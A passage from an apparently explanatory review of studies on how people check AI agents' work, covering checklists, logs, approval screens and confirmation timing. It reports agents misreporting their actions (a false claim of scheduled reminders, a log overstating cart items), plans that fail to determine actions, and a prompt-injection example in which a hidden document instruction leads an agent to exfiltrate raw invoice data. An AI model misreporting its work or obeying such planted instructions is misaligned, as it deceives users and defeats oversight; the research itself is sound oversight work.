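The agent made these assumptions about what the user wants only when it reached the aquarium's website, so a plan written in advance could not have listed them. Participants liked being asked questions, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every small decision would overburden users.

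In their second study, the researchers tried three ways of summarising what the agent had done. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of its actions, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect task difficulty. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

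Seeing an agent's process clearly can help people remember it. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who saw the agent's work as a workflow recalled 94% of its major steps, compared with 57% for those who saw a chat log. But in one task, the agent read existing reviews and then failed to use them to filter out old ones, so someone could remember the reading step and still miss the mistake.

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and participants could click on a requirement or an assumption to open the relevant part of the log. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

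Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the log, a difference of only two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The gain came entirely from accepting correct answers that they had rejected when using the log.

When people recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log, though with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. In this study, the new display did not reduce the number of wrong answers people accepted, and their average confidence when they accepted one was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the log. The confidence interval for that increase only just excludes zero, so a larger study would need to confirm it.

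### When the stated goal is generated text

Another problem was that the researchers filled in the checklist's green ticks from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Any real system that relied on the agent's account would have the same weakness.

The tablet in Belsare and colleagues' experiment displayed the same goal variable that the software used to steer the robot arm. The software could be wrong about what the user wanted, but the display accurately showed the goal the robot was acting on. A language model, by contrast, generates its plan as text and then generates the action in a separate step. The action may depend on the plan, but also on anything else in the model's input, so the two are not guaranteed to match.

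In He's experiment, participants saw or produced a top-rated plan 717 times, and the agent still got the wrong result in 235 of those cases. In about half of the failures, the agent used a wrong detail, such as an incorrect value for part of an action. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action.

That failure rate of one in three depends heavily on the trip to Japan, which accounts for about 108 of the roughly 125 failures in the groups that could not edit plans. When the plan for the alarm or the flights was correct, the agent followed it more than 90% of the time. A user who had seen the agent follow those plans might well trust it with the trip.

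Reports written after an action can be wrong too. Gumbo told one user that it had scheduled reminders, but it had no access to the notification system. When one of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants ordered food, the agent's log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, though the browser showed only two.

*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence from Barez and colleagues that an agent's stated plans and reasons may be plausible justifications that do not determine what it does. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a way to test this when a model writes a checklist or similar structure before making a decision. The researchers edit the checklist, leave the original input unchanged, and see whether the decision changes accordingly. For an assistant that books travel, the test might change "morning flight" to "evening flight" in the plan. If the assistant still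 booked the morning flight, the displayed plan would not have determined the booking.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar intervention on agents moving around a simulated grid. Edits to the reasoning text strongly changed which action the model preferred. This suggests that letting users correct a plan can change what the agent does.

Other results from the grid give less reason to rely on the text alone. The model's preference for an action settled well before the reasoning ended, so some of the later text may have had little effect on the choice. The model sometimes changed its preferred action while reasoning, but changes in the accuracy of its stated beliefs explained only a small part of this. A user could therefore confirm that every stated belief was correct and still not know what the agent would do. The experiment used a simple artificial world,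 and plans for everyday tasks may influence actions more or less than the reasoning did here.

A display doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed an approval screen that takes the tool, the file and the recipient from a separate record of what the software is about to do. Above these, it shows the user's original instruction word for word.

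In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks normal, so an ordinary permission prompt gives the user no reason to object. The new screen shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and links to the recorded steps that support this.

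Quoting an instruction back lets users compare the action with what they asked for, but it does not show how the agent interpreted the request, including which meaning it chose if the instruction was ambiguous. The aquarium user never mentioned where the family lived, so quoting the request would not have revealed the assumption about residency.

### What approval costs the user

Hossain and colleagues tested their screen with 80 volunteers, who each decided whether to approve 12 actions. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. Twenty people used each of four displays:

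| | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s | 27 |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s | 32 |
| Details, instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s | 44 |
| New screen | 24% | 86% | 33 s | 43 |

More information helped people catch unsafe actions, reducing approval of those actions much more than approval of legitimate ones. The benefit of the new screen's layout is less certain. The screen contained the same facts as the full log, and people using it approved an estimated 8 percentage points fewer unsafe actions, with an interval from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each display.

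People made better decisions with the new screen than with the short description, but took about twice as long. The tradeoff would be different in daily use, where unsafe requests are presumably much rarer than the study's one in two. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. With the short description, they would approve between five and six of the unsafe requests and refuse about 82 legitimate ones. With the new screen, they would approve between two and three unsafe requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. They would also spend roughly nine hours on the decisions instead of four and a half.

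That trade may be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for renaming files. The calculation also overstates how well both displays would work in practice, because people who almost never see an unsafe request are likely to read less carefully than volunteers for whom half the requests are unsafe.

Outside the laboratory, some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also allows whatever code the script contains. Incident reports cannot show how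 often unsupervised agents cause harm, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Participants in He's study found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating when they took part in planning, and it required more effort when they took part in execution. Involvement also lowered their confidence without making them better at spotting flawed plans. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed and doubted that people needed to see everything the agent would do.

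Placing confirmations more carefully can reduce the time spent on checks and repeated work. Suppose an agent takes ten one-minute steps and makes a mistake in the third, and each check takes the user half a minute. A single check at the end adds 8.5 minutes, including eight repeated steps. Checking after every step adds 6 minutes, including one repeated step. Checking after the fifth and tenth steps adds only 4 minutes, including three repeated steps. These totals exclude any further checks on the repeated work and assume that the user spots the mistake at the first opportunity.

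*When Should Users Check?* (2025) uses a model of this trade-off to decide when an agent should ask for confirmation. Forty-eight people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes, both with confirmations at points set by the model and with a single confirmation at the end. The intermediate confirmations reduced task completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. But the model is designed to save time, and a schedule that saves time may not be the best one for catching mistakes that people tend to overlook.

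Developers also try to reduce how often agents ask users before acting. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its coding agent, Claude Code, shows 84% fewer prompts when it can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can affect. This works only if the limits are set correctly, and it does not help the user notice when the agent has misunderstood the request and is writing the wrong program within those limits.

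Some agents ask the user to approve the whole plan instead of each step. The user then makes only one decision, so getting it right matters more. However, participants in He's experiment trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones.
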